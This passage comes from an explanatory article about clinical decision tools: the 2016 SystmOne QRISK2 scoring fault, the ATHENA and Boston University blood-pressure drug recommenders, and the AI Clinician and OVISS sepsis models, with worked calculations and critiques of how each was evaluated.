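The first lists covered only scores since October 2015 and named about 20 patients for each GP partner. By June, TPP estimated the number of patients at 260,000 to 270,000, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices.

This figure is better understood as a count of records to review than of wrong scores. TPP's reports listed four groups of patients, all of whom had apparently crossed a treatment threshold or had a condition that warranted a statin regardless of their score. A patient whose true risk was 6% but who had been scored at 4% would not have appeared in any of these groups. Geddes wrote that the average gap between old and new scores seemed relatively small, so there may have been many such patients.

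The figure may also include people whom the fault never harmed. The reports compared each patient's old score with a new one calculated from current data, and patients had aged in the meantime. Someone who was 55 in 2010 was 61 in 2016, and in the PREVENT example those six years alone are enough to put a man over the threshold. Separating the two causes would require recalculating the old scores from the old data. TPP expected only a "handful" of patients to need to see their GP.

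In 2014, guidance in England had also lowered the threshold for offering a statin from a ten-year risk of 20% to 10%. Advice from two NHS England clinical directors, which Geddes attached to his letter, set out four groups in order of priority. The first was people not taking a statin whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more, and the second was those whose score had risen from below 10% to between 10% and 20%. The third was people taking statins after a score of 10% or more who now scored below 10%. The fourth was people with untreated high blood pressure whose risk had risen to 20% or more, which at the time could qualify them for blood pressure drugs.

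Patients already taking statins posed the hardest problem. Statins lower cholesterol, which lowers the score. A new score of 8% might mean that the patient had never needed the drug, or that the drug was working. The clinical directors advised doctors to admit that they did not know the correct untreated score. The patient could then stay on the statin or try stopping it and have the score recalculated every year.

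The harm to people who missed a statin is just as uncertain. It is unclear how many people went without one because of SystmOne's scores, partly because doctors do not always follow the score and patients do not always accept the drug. Neither Geddes's letter nor the MHRA's statement gives the number of heart attacks or strokes among patients with falsely low scores.

### Why typing the data in gave the right answer

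The fault affected scores when SystmOne filled in the calculator from the patient's record, or when a practice searched all its records for people at high risk. The score was correct if a doctor cleared the calculator and typed in the patient's details, or used the QRISK2 website instead. The MHRA sent GPs to the website in May 2016 while TPP repaired its version, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *MHRA investigates problems with cardiovascular risk calculator used in GP practices* (2016).

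This is because a person who types "smoker" translates the record into the formula's input themselves, without TPP's table. Manual and automatic entry used the same formula, but only automatic entry relied on the faulty table.

Any GP using SystmOne could therefore have found the fault in a few minutes by taking a patient with an affected code and comparing the automatic score with one calculated by hand. Such checks did not expose the fault for about seven years, for good reasons. The built-in calculator existed to spare doctors the typing, so repeating the work by hand defeated its purpose. Most patients did not have an affected code, so a single comparison would often have shown no difference. A doctor who did get two different scores might reasonably have blamed a typing mistake.

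The scores did not look wrong either. Pate and colleagues found that even sound versions of QRISK2 give widely different scores for the same patient, so a doctor could not have told by instinct that an 8% should have been an 11%. Judging the recommendation would not have revealed the error, because it is sensible both to offer a statin at 11% and to withhold it at 8%.

Reading the research behind QRISK2 would have reassured the doctor without revealing the errors, because the research was not at fault. Recalculating the score would also have missed them if the doctor had copied the inputs from the pre-filled calculator, because those inputs were already wrong. To find the errors, the doctor had to check the pre-filled values against the record or ask the patient. This is a narrow form of reviewing the basis, and it needs no mathematics, but someone has to suspect that the software filled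 in the data incorrectly, a step it was supposed to make effortless.

TPP could have created a few hundred test patients, covering every relevant code, and compared SystmOne's scores with those from the website, which no individual GP could do between appointments.

### What British guidance recommends now

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes treatment guidance for England, now recommends QRISK3, the successor to QRISK2. Its *Cardiovascular disease* (2023) advises doctors to use QRISK3 for people aged 25 to 84 without cardiovascular disease, except groups already known to be at high risk. It recommends offering 20 mg of atorvastatin, a statin, to people who score 10% or more if lifestyle changes are ineffective or unsuitable. It also advises against ruling out the drug below 10% if the patient wants it or the score may underestimate their risk.

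QRISK3 corrects some of the error in the QRISK2 model. QRISK2 does not include migraine, lupus, severe mental illness, erectile dysfunction, steroid tablets or certain antipsychotic drugs, and may underestimate risk in people who have any of these conditions or take any of these drugs. NICE still accepts QRISK2 where a practice's software has no newer version.

Most risk scores still relied on that exception in 2023/24, when 92% came from QRISK2, according to figures that the GPs' IT committee cited in Pulse's *Ongoing QRISK calculator saga impacting patient safety and GP workload, BMA warns*. The other 8% came from doctors who typed 22 pieces of information into the QRISK3 website. The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, blamed the delay in updating the software on apparent concerns about funding and liability.

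The 2016 incident is one cause of the delay. Ardens, a company that makes templates for GP record systems, considered building QRISK3 into SystmOne and its rival EMIS. Ardens' *QRISK3 calculator* cites the incident as one reason the company decided against this, and directs doctors to the website with a warning about typing mistakes. This avoids an implementation error but introduces the risk of typing errors, and it leaves most doctors using a model that NICE regards as second best.

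The QRISK website is no longer a good alternative either. NICE's *Update information* (2023), a running list of changes to the guideline, records that NICE removed the reference to the online QRISK3 in October 2025 because health professionals should not use it for direct patient care. The QRISK site carries the same warning and tells professionals to use an accredited clinical system. A doctor could still use the site to test the built-in calculator with invented patients, but should not use it to treat real ones, even though the MHRA sent GPs there for correct scores in 2016.

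Scotland uses its own calculator, ASSIGN. *Cardiovascular (CVD) Risk Assessment* (Smith, 2025), a letter from Scotland's chief medical officer, introduced version 2.0 and a risk threshold of 10%, down from 20%. The older website had stopped running after a "major fault" in November 2024. The letter does not mention wrong scores.

The further failures of British calculators reported in 2025 were outages. QRISK2 stopped working for a time in EMIS in September. The same month, QRISK2 and QRISK3 were unavailable until the 12th in Vision+, an add-on to another record system, according to INPS's *Vision+ QRISK2 & QRISK3 Calculators Not Available* (2025). There appears to be no public report from 2025 or 2026 of a British risk calculator giving wrong scores on the scale of 2016.

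That is only mildly reassuring. Doctors notice an outage the same day because they get no score, whereas SystmOne's wrong scores continued for about seven years. Another mapping error could also happen. EMIS told Pulse that QRISK2 still used the older Read codes although EMIS's own system had moved to a different set, so someone has to translate between the two. PHG Foundation's *Risk prediction tools in primary care* recommends better shared infrastructure, which could include libraries of risk tools that connect to every record system through standard interfaces. Developers could then test each translation once and thoroughly, though a mistake they missed would affect far more than 2,600 practices.

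## ATHENA and the Boston University model: two ways to rank blood pressure drugs

Risk equations such as PREVENT help a doctor decide whether a patient needs a drug. Two other programs help the doctor choose which one, and they work in very different ways. ATHENA, which researchers at Stanford University and the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) made for veterans' clinics, applies rules from treatment guidelines. A Boston University model from 2023 searches hospital records for similar patients and compares how they did on each drug.

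Both systems can rank drugs for the same hypothetical patient, a 68-year-old man with diabetes who takes amlodipine. His blood pressure is 158/84, his heart rate is 54 and his blood potassium is 4.7 mmol/L, which is normal.

### How an ATHENA rule produces a recommendation

ATHENA's rules, which number in the hundreds according to the VA's trial registration, came from the 1997 US blood pressure guideline and the VA's own guideline. *Guideline-Based Decision Support for Hypertension with ATHENA DSS* (Goldstein, 2006) describes how the system copies patient data from the VA's records every night and prepares its advice in advance. The advice appears in a pop-up window when the doctor opens the patient's record. The overnight copy cannot include a blood pressure measured that morning, but a doctor can enter new data and get revised advice almost at once, according to *Translating research into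 practice* (Goldstein, Coleman and Tu, 2004).

Shankar, Tu and Musen describe ATHENA's steps in *Medical Arguments in an Automated Health Care System*. ATHENA checks that the guideline covers the patient, finds his target blood pressure, decides whether he is above it and assigns him to a risk group. It then looks for illnesses that favor particular drugs. A "compelling" indication is a stronger reason to use a drug than a "relative" one. In their example, high systolic pressure with normal diastolic pressure (the lower number) is a compelling indication for a thiazide diuretic, and diabetes is a relative one.

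The invented patient has both conditions, his blood pressure is above target, and he does not take a thiazide, so ATHENA would recommend adding one. The system can also recommend replacing a drug when one of the patient's illnesses rules it out and another class suits him better, or removing a drug when his others already control his pressure.

A doctor who wants to know why ATHENA recommended the thiazide can click through the patient's data, the rule, the guideline passage behind the rule and a summary of a supporting study. Shankar and colleagues also built in a reason to reject the advice: the program may have made a wrong assumption about missing data. For example, if the patient has unrecorded gout, which thiazides can worsen, the recommendation may be bad even though the rule is sound.

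These layers match what clinicians asked for in a survey of 58 primary care professionals. Most wanted to see at least the rules, and a third also wanted the guideline and the medical literature.

### Checking ATHENA's rules and data

A doctor can recompute this recommendation without a computer by reading the rule and checking that the patient meets its conditions. In *Offline testing of the ATHENA Hypertension decision support system knowledge base*, a physician did this for 100 test cases, using the guidelines and written descriptions of the rules. Recomputing worked, but the physician made more mistakes than the software. The two disagreed on 19 drug recommendations. ATHENA had given the more complete answer in 15, and the wording of the rules had misled the physician in three. The last disagreement exposed a fault in ATHENA, which was missing a rule that appeared in the written description.

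Once ATHENA was in use, the faults clinicians found were in the patient data. In *Post-fielding Surveillance of a Guideline-based Decision Support System*, Chan, Martins and colleagues put a comment box in the pop-up window and collected 835 comments in 15 months from 44 of the 91 clinicians who used it. Most reports of errors were false alarms, such as a doctor questioning a diagnosis that was in the patient's chart. But 23 comments pointed to real faults, and 19 of those were about the same one, in which the system had dropped active prescriptions from the patient's drug list.

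With that fault, ATHENA might not register the invented patient's amlodipine and could advise starting a drug he already takes. He or his doctor would probably notice that error, but a missing diagnosis is easier to overlook. If the file ATHENA reads does not list a patient's diabetes, ATHENA cannot apply its diabetes rules to him. VA records had such gaps. Stanford FSI's *Hypertension*, a page of research summaries, includes a study of 148 patients and nine diagnoses that affect the choice of blood pressure drug. For eight of the nine, clinicians' problem lists captured more than 49% of the cases in the chart notes, so for some diagnoses they may have missed as many as half. Files of diagnoses from past visits captured more than 80% for eight of the nine.

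The similar fault in SystmOne lasted about seven years, whereas ATHENA's team usually read comments within a week. But the team was running a research study with 91 clinicians, and a company serving thousands of practices would need many more people to do the same.

### What ATHENA changed in a trial

Readable rules do not guarantee better treatment. *Impact of the ATHENA Decision Support System for Hypertension Management* (Goldstein, Martins and colleagues, 2005) describes a trial that randomly assigned clinicians at three VA medical centers to receive either ATHENA's advice or a simple pop-up reminder about blood pressure. At patients' first visits with blood pressure above target, clinicians with the reminder intensified treatment 26% of the time. The odds were 1.26 times as high with ATHENA, which corresponds to about 31% of visits.

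Average systolic pressure was nearly the same in both groups, at 138 mm Hg with ATHENA and 139 with the reminder, and chance could explain the difference. Patients made only about three visits each during the trial, which Goldstein and colleagues suggest may have been too few. The reminder may also have helped the comparison group, since it too prompted doctors to act.

### How the Boston model predicts the effect of each drug

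*Personalized hypertension treatment recommendations by a data-driven model* (2023) uses records of about 42,750 patients at Boston Medical Center from 2012 to 2019. Hu, Huerta and colleagues divided each patient's history into 90-day periods and averaged the measurements within each. Each of the 432,096 periods has 144 items of data, such as past blood pressures, other vital signs, laboratory results, age, race and ZIP code. The model predicts the patient's average systolic pressure in the next period under each of seven drug classes.

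For thiazides, the Boston University model uses data from periods when patients took a thiazide to fit an equation that predicts the next systolic pressure. The fitting method limits the influence of extreme values, such as those caused by typing errors. Each item of data gets a coefficient β, which shows how strongly that item predicts the next pressure.

The model then uses the coefficients to find similar patients. The distance between the patient and someone in the records is

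distance = √(sum of β² × (patient's value − other person's value)²),

added up over all the items. Suppose the coefficient is 0.5 for systolic pressure and 0.1 for age, and every other item is equal. A 68-year-old with a pressure of 150 is 0.5 × 8 = 4 units from the invented patient. A 48-year-old with a pressure of 158 is only 0.1 × 20 = 2 units away, so the model treats the man who is 20 years younger as the closer match. A doctor might well choose the other one.

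Next, the model averages the blood pressures that a set number of nearest neighbors had in the following period. That average is its prediction for the invented patient on a thiazide. The model repeats the process for every other drug class, with a new equation and new neighbors each time.

Hu and colleagues added six rules that Boston clinicians had suggested. One excludes beta-blockers if the pulse is below 60, as this patient's is. Another excludes ACE inhibitors and ARBs, two related families of drugs that relax the blood vessels, if potassium is above 4.5, as his is. This conflicts with a third rule, which says that a patient with diabetes, like him, should "likely" take a drug from one of those two families. This example follows the exclusion because its wording is firmer, which leaves four drug classes.

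Finally, the model turns the predictions into probabilities. The probability for each drug is e^(−ξ × predicted pressure) divided by the sum of that expression over all the drugs. The developers choose ξ. The table uses invented predictions and two possible values of ξ.

| Drug class | Predicted systolic pressure | Probability if ξ = 0.2 | Probability if ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiazide diuretic | 141 | 45% | 94% |
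| Spironolactone type | 144 | 25% | 5% |
| Amlodipine type (current drug) | 146 | 17% | 1% |
| Loop diuretic | 147 | 14% | under 1% |

Boston University's *New Artificial Intelligence Program Could Help Treat Hypertension* describes these figures as each drug's "probability of success." That is misleading, because the same predictions can give the thiazide 45% or 94% depending on ξ, and neither percentage is the chance that the patient will reach his target. Hu and colleagues interpret the figure as confidence that a drug will produce the lowest blood pressure.

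To avoid needless switching, the model recommends a new drug only if the predicted improvement exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 3 mm Hg, the thiazide's predicted advantage of 5 mm Hg over amlodipine would be enough. Both systems would therefore recommend a thiazide, but ATHENA would add it to the amlodipine, while the Boston model, which ranks single drugs, would replace the amlodipine with it. Hu and colleagues leave it to the doctor to combine drugs from the list.

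### Where the predicted gain comes from

The best version of the model predicted that systolic pressure would fall by an average of 14.2 mm Hg if patients took the drugs it recommended. The average fall was 8.35 mm Hg under the treatment doctors prescribed. The predicted fall is 70% larger, and the difference of about 6 mm Hg would be a substantial benefit if it were real.

But no patient took a drug because the model recommended it. Its choice matched the doctor's in only 29% of cases. In the rest, nobody could observe the recommended drug's effect, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that only the predictive model could estimate it. They therefore compared predicted results for the model with measured results for the doctors.

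This favors the model, because a drug can rank first either by being the best or by having a prediction that is too low. Suppose all seven drug classes would work equally well for a patient, and each prediction has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 4.3 mm Hg. The lowest of the seven predictions will then be, on average, 5.8 mm Hg below the true value, which is almost the whole reported gain. Errors of that size are plausible, because an average of 12 neighbors' pressures has a standard error of about 4.3 mm Hg if the individual pressures have a standard deviation of 15. The real errors may be smaller or positively correlated, which would shrink the effect, so this does not prove that the gain is false. But a predicted gain of 6 mm Hg is weak evidence of a gain in patients.

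Rebecca Mishuris, one of the model's developers, said in the university's article that such models "actually perform better than standard of care," but the paper says the results still need testing in a clinical trial.

### Why past prescriptions are not a trial

Doctors had reasons for choosing each drug, so the patients who took one drug differed from those who took another. Suppose drugs A and B work equally well. Patients who take their pills reliably end up at 130 mm Hg on either drug, and patients who often forget end up at 145. Doctors give A to 80 reliable patients and 20 forgetful ones. They give B to 20 reliable patients and 80 forgetful ones, perhaps because B is easier to take. The average is then 133 on A and 142 on B. Comparing these averages would make A look better by 9 mm Hg, but the whole difference comes from the patients, a problem statisticians call confounding.

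Comparing similar patients removes the problem if the records show who forgets their pills. The Boston model matches patients on 144 items, including age, other illnesses and past blood pressures, so it should remove some of the confounding, but it cannot match on something the doctor noticed and never wrote down. A randomized trial avoids this because chance decides who gets which drug, so forgetful patients end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers.

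The thiazide group also includes people who had already taken the drug for years. Many people whom it did not help, or made ill, would have stopped taking it by then, so thiazides look better than they would for someone starting one. Herzog, Ilan Ber and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Deep Neural Network-Based Model for First-Line Hypertension Management*, reduced this problem by training a different model on 16,917 newly diagnosed patients at the Mayo Clinic. They also counted a treatment as successful only if it controlled blood pressure without moderate or severe side effects, whereas the Boston model ignores side effects. But the Mayo doctors also had reasons for choosing each patient's drug, so differences in results may still partly reflect differences between the patients.

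The Boston model's most surprising result looks like confounding. For patients on several blood pressure drugs, it predicted an average fall of 14.3 mm Hg on a single drug, compared with the 8.1 they achieved on their combinations. Taking fewer of these drugs is unlikely to lower blood pressure more. The difference probably arises because doctors give one drug to patients whose pressure is easy to control and several to patients whose pressure is not. Hu and colleagues take the result to mean that doctors may underestimate how many patients could stop a drug. They cite a trial in which older patients who cut back were about as likely to stay below 150 mm Hg after 12 weeks as those who did not. That supports stopping some drugs in some patients, but it does not suggest that their pressure would fall further.

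### What the prescriber can check in the Boston model

The doctor could not recompute the hypothetical patient's figure of 141 without the fitted coefficients and the hospital's patient records, which are not public, though researchers can request access.

Doctors can partly review the basis for a recommendation. The method is easy to describe to a patient ("people like you had lower blood pressure on this drug"), and Hu and colleagues produced profiles of the neighbors behind each type of recommendation. These profiles show who the neighbors were, but not why the drug suited them. Black patients made up 86% of the neighbors for the spironolactone type, compared with half of all patients in the data. Hu and colleagues warn that race may stand in for unmeasured social and environmental factors. A doctor who objected to race influencing a prescription could not remove its influence by deleting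 a rule, because race affects the recommendation through the coefficients and the choice of neighbors.

A doctor can still judge whether the model's recommendation is reasonable. Clinicians at Boston Medical Center reviewed 350 of its recommendations and accepted 307, or 88%. They rejected 19 because the model had cut a combination down to one drug. In most of the other 24, the patient needed a particular drug for another condition, such as a beta-blocker for an irregular heartbeat, or the model had missed a reason to avoid a drug. The paper's term for this review, "sanity check," is more accurate than "clinically validated," the term Boston University's article applies to the model because of it. The reviewers could tell that a thiazide was a reasonable choice for a patient, but they couldn't check the claim that it would lower his pressure by 5 mm Hg more than amlodipine, which is the reason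 to use the model.

### Readable rules or individual predictions

The best argument for rules is that people can dispute them. VA clinicians disagreed over whether ATHENA should follow the VA's guideline or the national one, and Goldstein describes conference calls to decide which new findings to include. Those who disagreed with a decision could still see what it was.

But rules go out of date, and a clear explanation does not help if the guideline behind it is wrong. According to a text from the American College of Clinical Pharmacy (ACCP), the 2003 US guideline accepted beta-blockers as a first choice for high blood pressure, but by 2017 most experts considered them inferior to the other first-choice drugs unless the patient had a specific reason to take one. Software that still followed the 2003 guideline would have recommended beta-blockers and cited the guideline correctly.

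A learned ranking can use far more information about a patient than a guideline does. It can also learn from people whom clinical trials often leave out, which is one of the developers' arguments for using Boston's records. It would be most useful when a guideline rates several drugs as equally good and the doctor has little basis for choosing, but this is also when a bad ranking is hardest to spot. Showing that the model's first choice works better than its second would require a trial.

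No such trial of the Boston or Mayo model appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026, and neither model seems to be in routine use. *The role of artificial intelligence in hypertension management*, a January 2026 review, still finds limited data on whether AI tools can select blood pressure drugs and doses safely and effectively.

Some current guidance individualizes treatment less. Hypertension Canada's *2025 Primary Care Guideline Responses to Frequent Questions* (2025) explains that its treatment algorithm names specific drugs and should suit most patients, an approach taken from a World Health Organization program. Doctors still use their discretion, and patients whose blood pressure is under control can stay on their current drugs. This approach loses any benefit of matching drugs to individuals, but a doctor can check a prescription by reading the algorithm.

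## The AI Clinician: learning sepsis treatment from hospital records

ATHENA and the Boston University model help a doctor choose a blood pressure drug at a single visit. Sepsis needs a new decision every few hours, and each dose changes the condition the doctor has to treat next. The AI Clinician, a program from 2018, used hospital records to learn a sequence of such decisions. Unlike a sepsis alert, it recommended doses. Its developers presented it as research rather than a finished device, and other researchers still build on its design.

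### Fluid, vasopressors or both

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The blood vessels relax, blood pressure falls, and the organs may get too little blood. Besides treating the infection, doctors can raise the pressure with intravenous fluid, which adds volume to the circulation, and with vasopressors. Vasopressors, such as norepinephrine, work almost at once by tightening the blood vessels and making the heart contract more strongly.

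Many patients need both fluids and vasopressors, and it is hard to decide how much of each to give and when. Excess fluid can collect in the tissues and harm the organs. The starting volume that SCCM suggests covers only the first three hours. There is little firm guidance after that, and the AI Clinician's developers wrote in 2019 that decades of research had not settled how much fluid an individual patient needs or when to start vasopressors. A doctor therefore has no agreed answer to compare a recommended dose with.

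### How the program learned

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used reinforcement learning in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). In reinforcement learning, software searches for the policy that earns the most reward, where a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state a patient can be in. The software usually learns by trial and error, which would be unethical with septic patients, so the developers built a simulation from the records of 17,083 intensive care stays at a Boston teaching hospital.

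For each patient, the researchers took up to 72 hours of data from around the start of sepsis and divided it into four-hour steps. Each step had 48 items of data, including age, weight, vital signs, laboratory results and earlier illnesses. They averaged repeated measurements such as heart rate and added up others, such as urine output. A clustering procedure then sorted the steps into 750 groups with similar data. Each group, called a state, has a number but no medical name. Two more states represent death and discharge.

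The actions were the 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. The lowest level of each was no treatment, and the other four each covered a quarter of the doses that doctors had given. The highest levels were more than 530 mL of fluid in four hours and more than 0.45 micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram of body weight per minute.

Next, the developers counted what had happened after each action. If doctors had chosen action 7 in state 212 on 100 occasions, and the patient was in state 60 four hours later on 20 of them, that move had a 20% chance in the simulation. The developers left out moves that they saw fewer than five times, so the program could not recommend treatments that doctors had rarely tried.

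A patient who was alive after 90 days earned a reward of +100, and one who had died earned −100. The value of action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = sum over s′ of T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γ × V(s′)],

where s′ is a state the patient might be in four hours later and T is the chance of getting there. R is the reward on arrival, which is zero unless the stay ends. V(s′) is the value of being in that next state if the best action follows at every later step. The factor γ, which the developers set at 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less.

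Because V is on the right-hand side, the value of a dose depends on the values of all the states that could follow it. The program calculated these values by policy iteration. It started with a random policy, calculated the value of every state under that policy, switched each state to its highest-valued action, and repeated the last two steps until no action changed. It could then rank the actions in each state by value and recommend the first.

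### Two states and two treatments

An invented example with two states shows the whole calculation. Patients in state 1 have low blood pressure, and patients in state 2 are improving. In both states the doctor can give fluid or a vasopressor.

| State | Treatment | Survives | Dies | Moves to state 2 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (low pressure) | Fluid | 30% | 20% | 50% | 49.6 |
| 1 (low pressure) | Vasopressor | 5% | 15% | 80% | 53.4 |
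| 2 (improving) | Fluid | 80% | 20% | – | 60 |
| 2 (improving) | Vasopressor | 90% | 10% | – | 80 |

State 2 comes first because nothing follows it. The vasopressor is worth (0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × 100) = 80 there and fluid is worth 60, so the vasopressor ranks first and the state has a value of 80. In state 1, the vasopressor is worth

(0.05 × 100) − (0.15 × 100) + (0.8 × 0.99 × 80) = 53.4.

The same sum for fluid gives 49.6, so the program recommends the vasopressor in state 1 as well.

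That recommendation assumes that the next doctor will also follow the program. If that doctor gives fluid in state 2 instead, that state is worth only 60. The values in state 1 then fall to 37.5 for the vasopressor and 39.7 for fluid, so fluid becomes the better choice there.

The recommendation can also depend on a single patient. Suppose the 90% survival in state 2 comes from ten recorded patients, nine of whom lived. If one more had died, survival would be 80%, the vasopressor would be worth 60, and the program would switch to fluid for patients in state 1. A doctor treating someone in state 1 would have no reason to look for the cause of the switch among patients in state 2.

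### Where a bedside check fails

A researcher can recompute the AI Clinician's recommendations. The developers put their code online in January 2019, and other researchers can apply for access to the Boston records. A doctor at the bedside would need the centers of all 750 clusters to work out the patient's state, then the table of values to look up the dose. The doctor would get a correct result, such as "state 212, low-dose vasopressor, value 71," but would learn nothing about the patient from it.

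Reviewing the basis for a recommendation is difficult because the state leaves out much of the patient's history. If a patient's mean arterial pressure is 50 for one hour and 72 for the next three, the four-hour average is 66.5, which is above the usual target of 65 and does not show the hour of dangerously low pressure. The program also does not account for how a patient got into a state, so patients with falling and recovering pressure may get the same advice.

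The states depend partly on chance, because the clustering procedure starts from random positions. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, using a simpler sepsis model with 100 states. They repeated the clustering four times with the same patients and algorithm but new starting positions. On average, the new versions agreed with the first on 26% of treatment choices, and on 14% when the model had 200 states. The AI Clinician had more states and may have been more stable, but its developers made 500 versions from different clusterings and kept the one with the best estimated result. A doctor could not have known how many of the other 499 would have recommended a different treatment.

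Some recommendations also rested on few patients. The developers reported in a 2019 reply to their critics that doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. They offered this as evidence of safety, since the program avoided treatments that doctors almost never used. In the other 237 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action 5% of the time or less. The training data average about 260 four-hour steps per state, so 5% is about 13 steps, a small number from which to estimate a difference in survival.

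The values may also describe a course of illness and treatment that no single patient went through, because the simulation can join one patient's first four hours to another patient's next four, and so on to discharge. Doctors can still recognize a dangerous dose, but they cannot judge from experience whether a dose raises the patient's chance of being alive in 90 days. Researchers have studied whether doctors follow such advice anyway, in experiments such as *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) and *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026).

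### Estimating results from patients who were treated differently

The developers could not try their policy on patients, so they used off-policy evaluation, which meant estimating the policy's results from patients whose doctors had made their own decisions. Their method, weighted importance sampling, relies mostly on patients whose treatment happened to match the policy. For each step, it takes the probability that the policy would choose the treatment the patient received and divides it by the probability that doctors would. Multiplying these ratios over the whole stay gives the patient's weight in the estimate.

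Suppose the policy always picks the same treatment, and doctors chose it half the time in a patient's first state and a fifth of the time in the second. A patient who got it both times has a weight of (1 ÷ 0.5) × (1 ÷ 0.2) = 10. A patient who got anything else at either step has a weight of zero. If only two patients got the policy's treatment at every step, one with a weight of 10 who survived and one with a weight of 2 who died, the policy's estimated value is (10 × 100 − 2 × 100) ÷ 12 ≈ 67. If their outcomes were reversed, it would be about −67.

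Matching patients quickly become rare as the number of steps grows. If doctors agree with the policy half the time at each step, only one patient in 8,192 will match for 13 steps in a row. Gottesman and colleagues counted the matches for a sepsis policy with 750 states and 25 actions, much like the AI Clinician's. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of 25 had any weight. These patients were also unusual, because their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy of always doing what doctors most often did would have matched only 167 patients.

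Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, three of the AI Clinician's developers, co-wrote that paper, so they knew about the problem. In their evaluation of the AI Clinician, they had the policy choose treatments other than the one it recommended 1% of the time, which kept the weights from falling to zero. The weights could still become tiny. If that 1% is spread evenly over the 24 other treatments, a single disagreement with a doctor who gave a treatment that doctors choose half the time cuts the patient's weight to less than a thousandth of what it was.

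The developers tested the chosen policy on 79,073 stays in 128 other American intensive care units. They estimated the value of the doctors' treatment at 56.9 and the AI Clinician's at 84.5. Gottesman and colleagues give a rough formula for converting such values into death rates. If stays averaged 14 steps, as they did in Boston, the doctors' 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of about 17%, close to the 16.4% who actually died in the hospital. The AI Clinician's 84.5 corresponds to between 1% and 2%. To achieve that, better doses of two familiar treatments would have had to prevent about nine in ten deaths. An error in the estimate is far more likely, especially since 10 to 15 years of attempts to find new sepsis treatments had failed, as the developers noted.

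The developers also plotted deaths against the gap between the dose each patient received and the recommended dose. Deaths were lowest where the gap was zero and rose on both sides. This pattern does not show that the recommended dose was best, because Gottesman and colleagues got similar U-shaped curves for their own policy, for one that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often. Most recommended doses are small on the scale of the graph, so the gap mainly measures how much treatment the patient received, and therefore how sick the patient was.

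### The critics and the developers' reply

In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) based their best argument on a graph in the 2018 paper. It showed that in most of the 500 versions, a policy of giving no patient fluid or vasopressors scored higher than the doctors' treatment. They wrote that this "does not pass the smell test."

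The developers answered a month later in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They explained that the no-drug policy scored well because only patients who had received no drugs matched it, and those were the healthiest. They argued that this could not explain the AI Clinician's score, because the system recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while doctors had given them 17% of the time. This makes that bias less likely, but the reply also confirms that the method can rank a deadly policy above real doctors. Patients whose treatment matched the AI Clinician's recommendations may also have been healthier in other ways.

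Another of the critics' arguments was weaker because it relied on one patient's chart from a model they had built themselves. Jeter and colleagues had asked for the AI Clinician's code in October 2018 and did not get a link until February 2019, so they built their own version. The chart they published showed the patient's blood pressure staying below 65 for hours while their version recommended no treatment. The developers objected that this was a different model, which used one-hour steps and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. They also pointed out that the patient's real doctors had tolerated a pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours with little change in vasopressor dose, so the case was probably unusual.

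Jeter and colleagues also worried about the four-hour steps. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within the same step, the record may show a normal average pressure alongside the vasopressor dose. The program could then learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure. The developers conceded that four hours was "quite coarse" and called it a compromise with the available data. They disagreed that vasopressors should be reserved for patients whose pressure is already low, citing a randomized trial in which earlier norepinephrine had improved control of shock.

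The two groups also disagreed about the reward. The critics wanted the program to be rewarded for keeping blood pressure normal, since that is what the drugs are for. The developers replied that treatments which improve such numbers can still worsen survival, and that trials of different blood pressure targets had found no difference in deaths. This is a good reason to reward survival, but the program then has to evaluate a dozen or more separate doses from one result at the end of the stay.

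To validate their simulation, the developers ran 2.5 million virtual patients through it under the doctors' policy. It predicted that 22.47% would die, and the actual figure was 22.5%. This close match shows that the simulation reproduces what happened under the treatment doctors gave, but not that it can predict what would have happened under a different treatment, and the recommendations depend on those predictions.

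In the 2018 paper, the developers called the program's decisions "individualized and clinically interpretable." Their evidence was a ranking of which data mattered most across all patients, and in the reply they agreed that it does not explain the advice for any individual. They also acknowledged a flaw in the graph of deaths against dose gaps. It used each patient's average gap, so someone who got a liter more fluid than recommended and later a liter less counted as having received the recommended dose.

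They called the AI Clinician a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device, and said it might have learned some wrong decisions. The original paper had also called for clinical trials. But its summary said that the program's choices were on average "reliably higher" in value than those of human clinicians, a claim that depended on the off-policy estimate.

### OVISS: when to start vasopressin

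Later researchers have studied a narrower question. Norepinephrine is the first vasopressor doctors give for septic shock, and vasopressin is a common second. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a model to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin in a patient already on norepinephrine. A yes-or-no choice is much easier to learn from records than a choice among 25 combinations, and a doctor can at least understand what the model recommends.

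The team trained the model on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on 628 others from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. The data also had finer time steps, of one hour each, for up to 120 hours. The inputs included age, weight, blood pressure, laboratory results and the dose of norepinephrine.

| | Doctors | OVISS model |
|---|---|---|
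| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (micrograms/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

Patients whose treatment matched the model's advice had 19% lower odds of dying in the hospital, after adjustment for recorded differences between patients. If 40% would otherwise have died, that would reduce the death rate to about 35%. This effect is far more believable than the AI Clinician's, but like the Boston University model's predictions, it is open to confounding.

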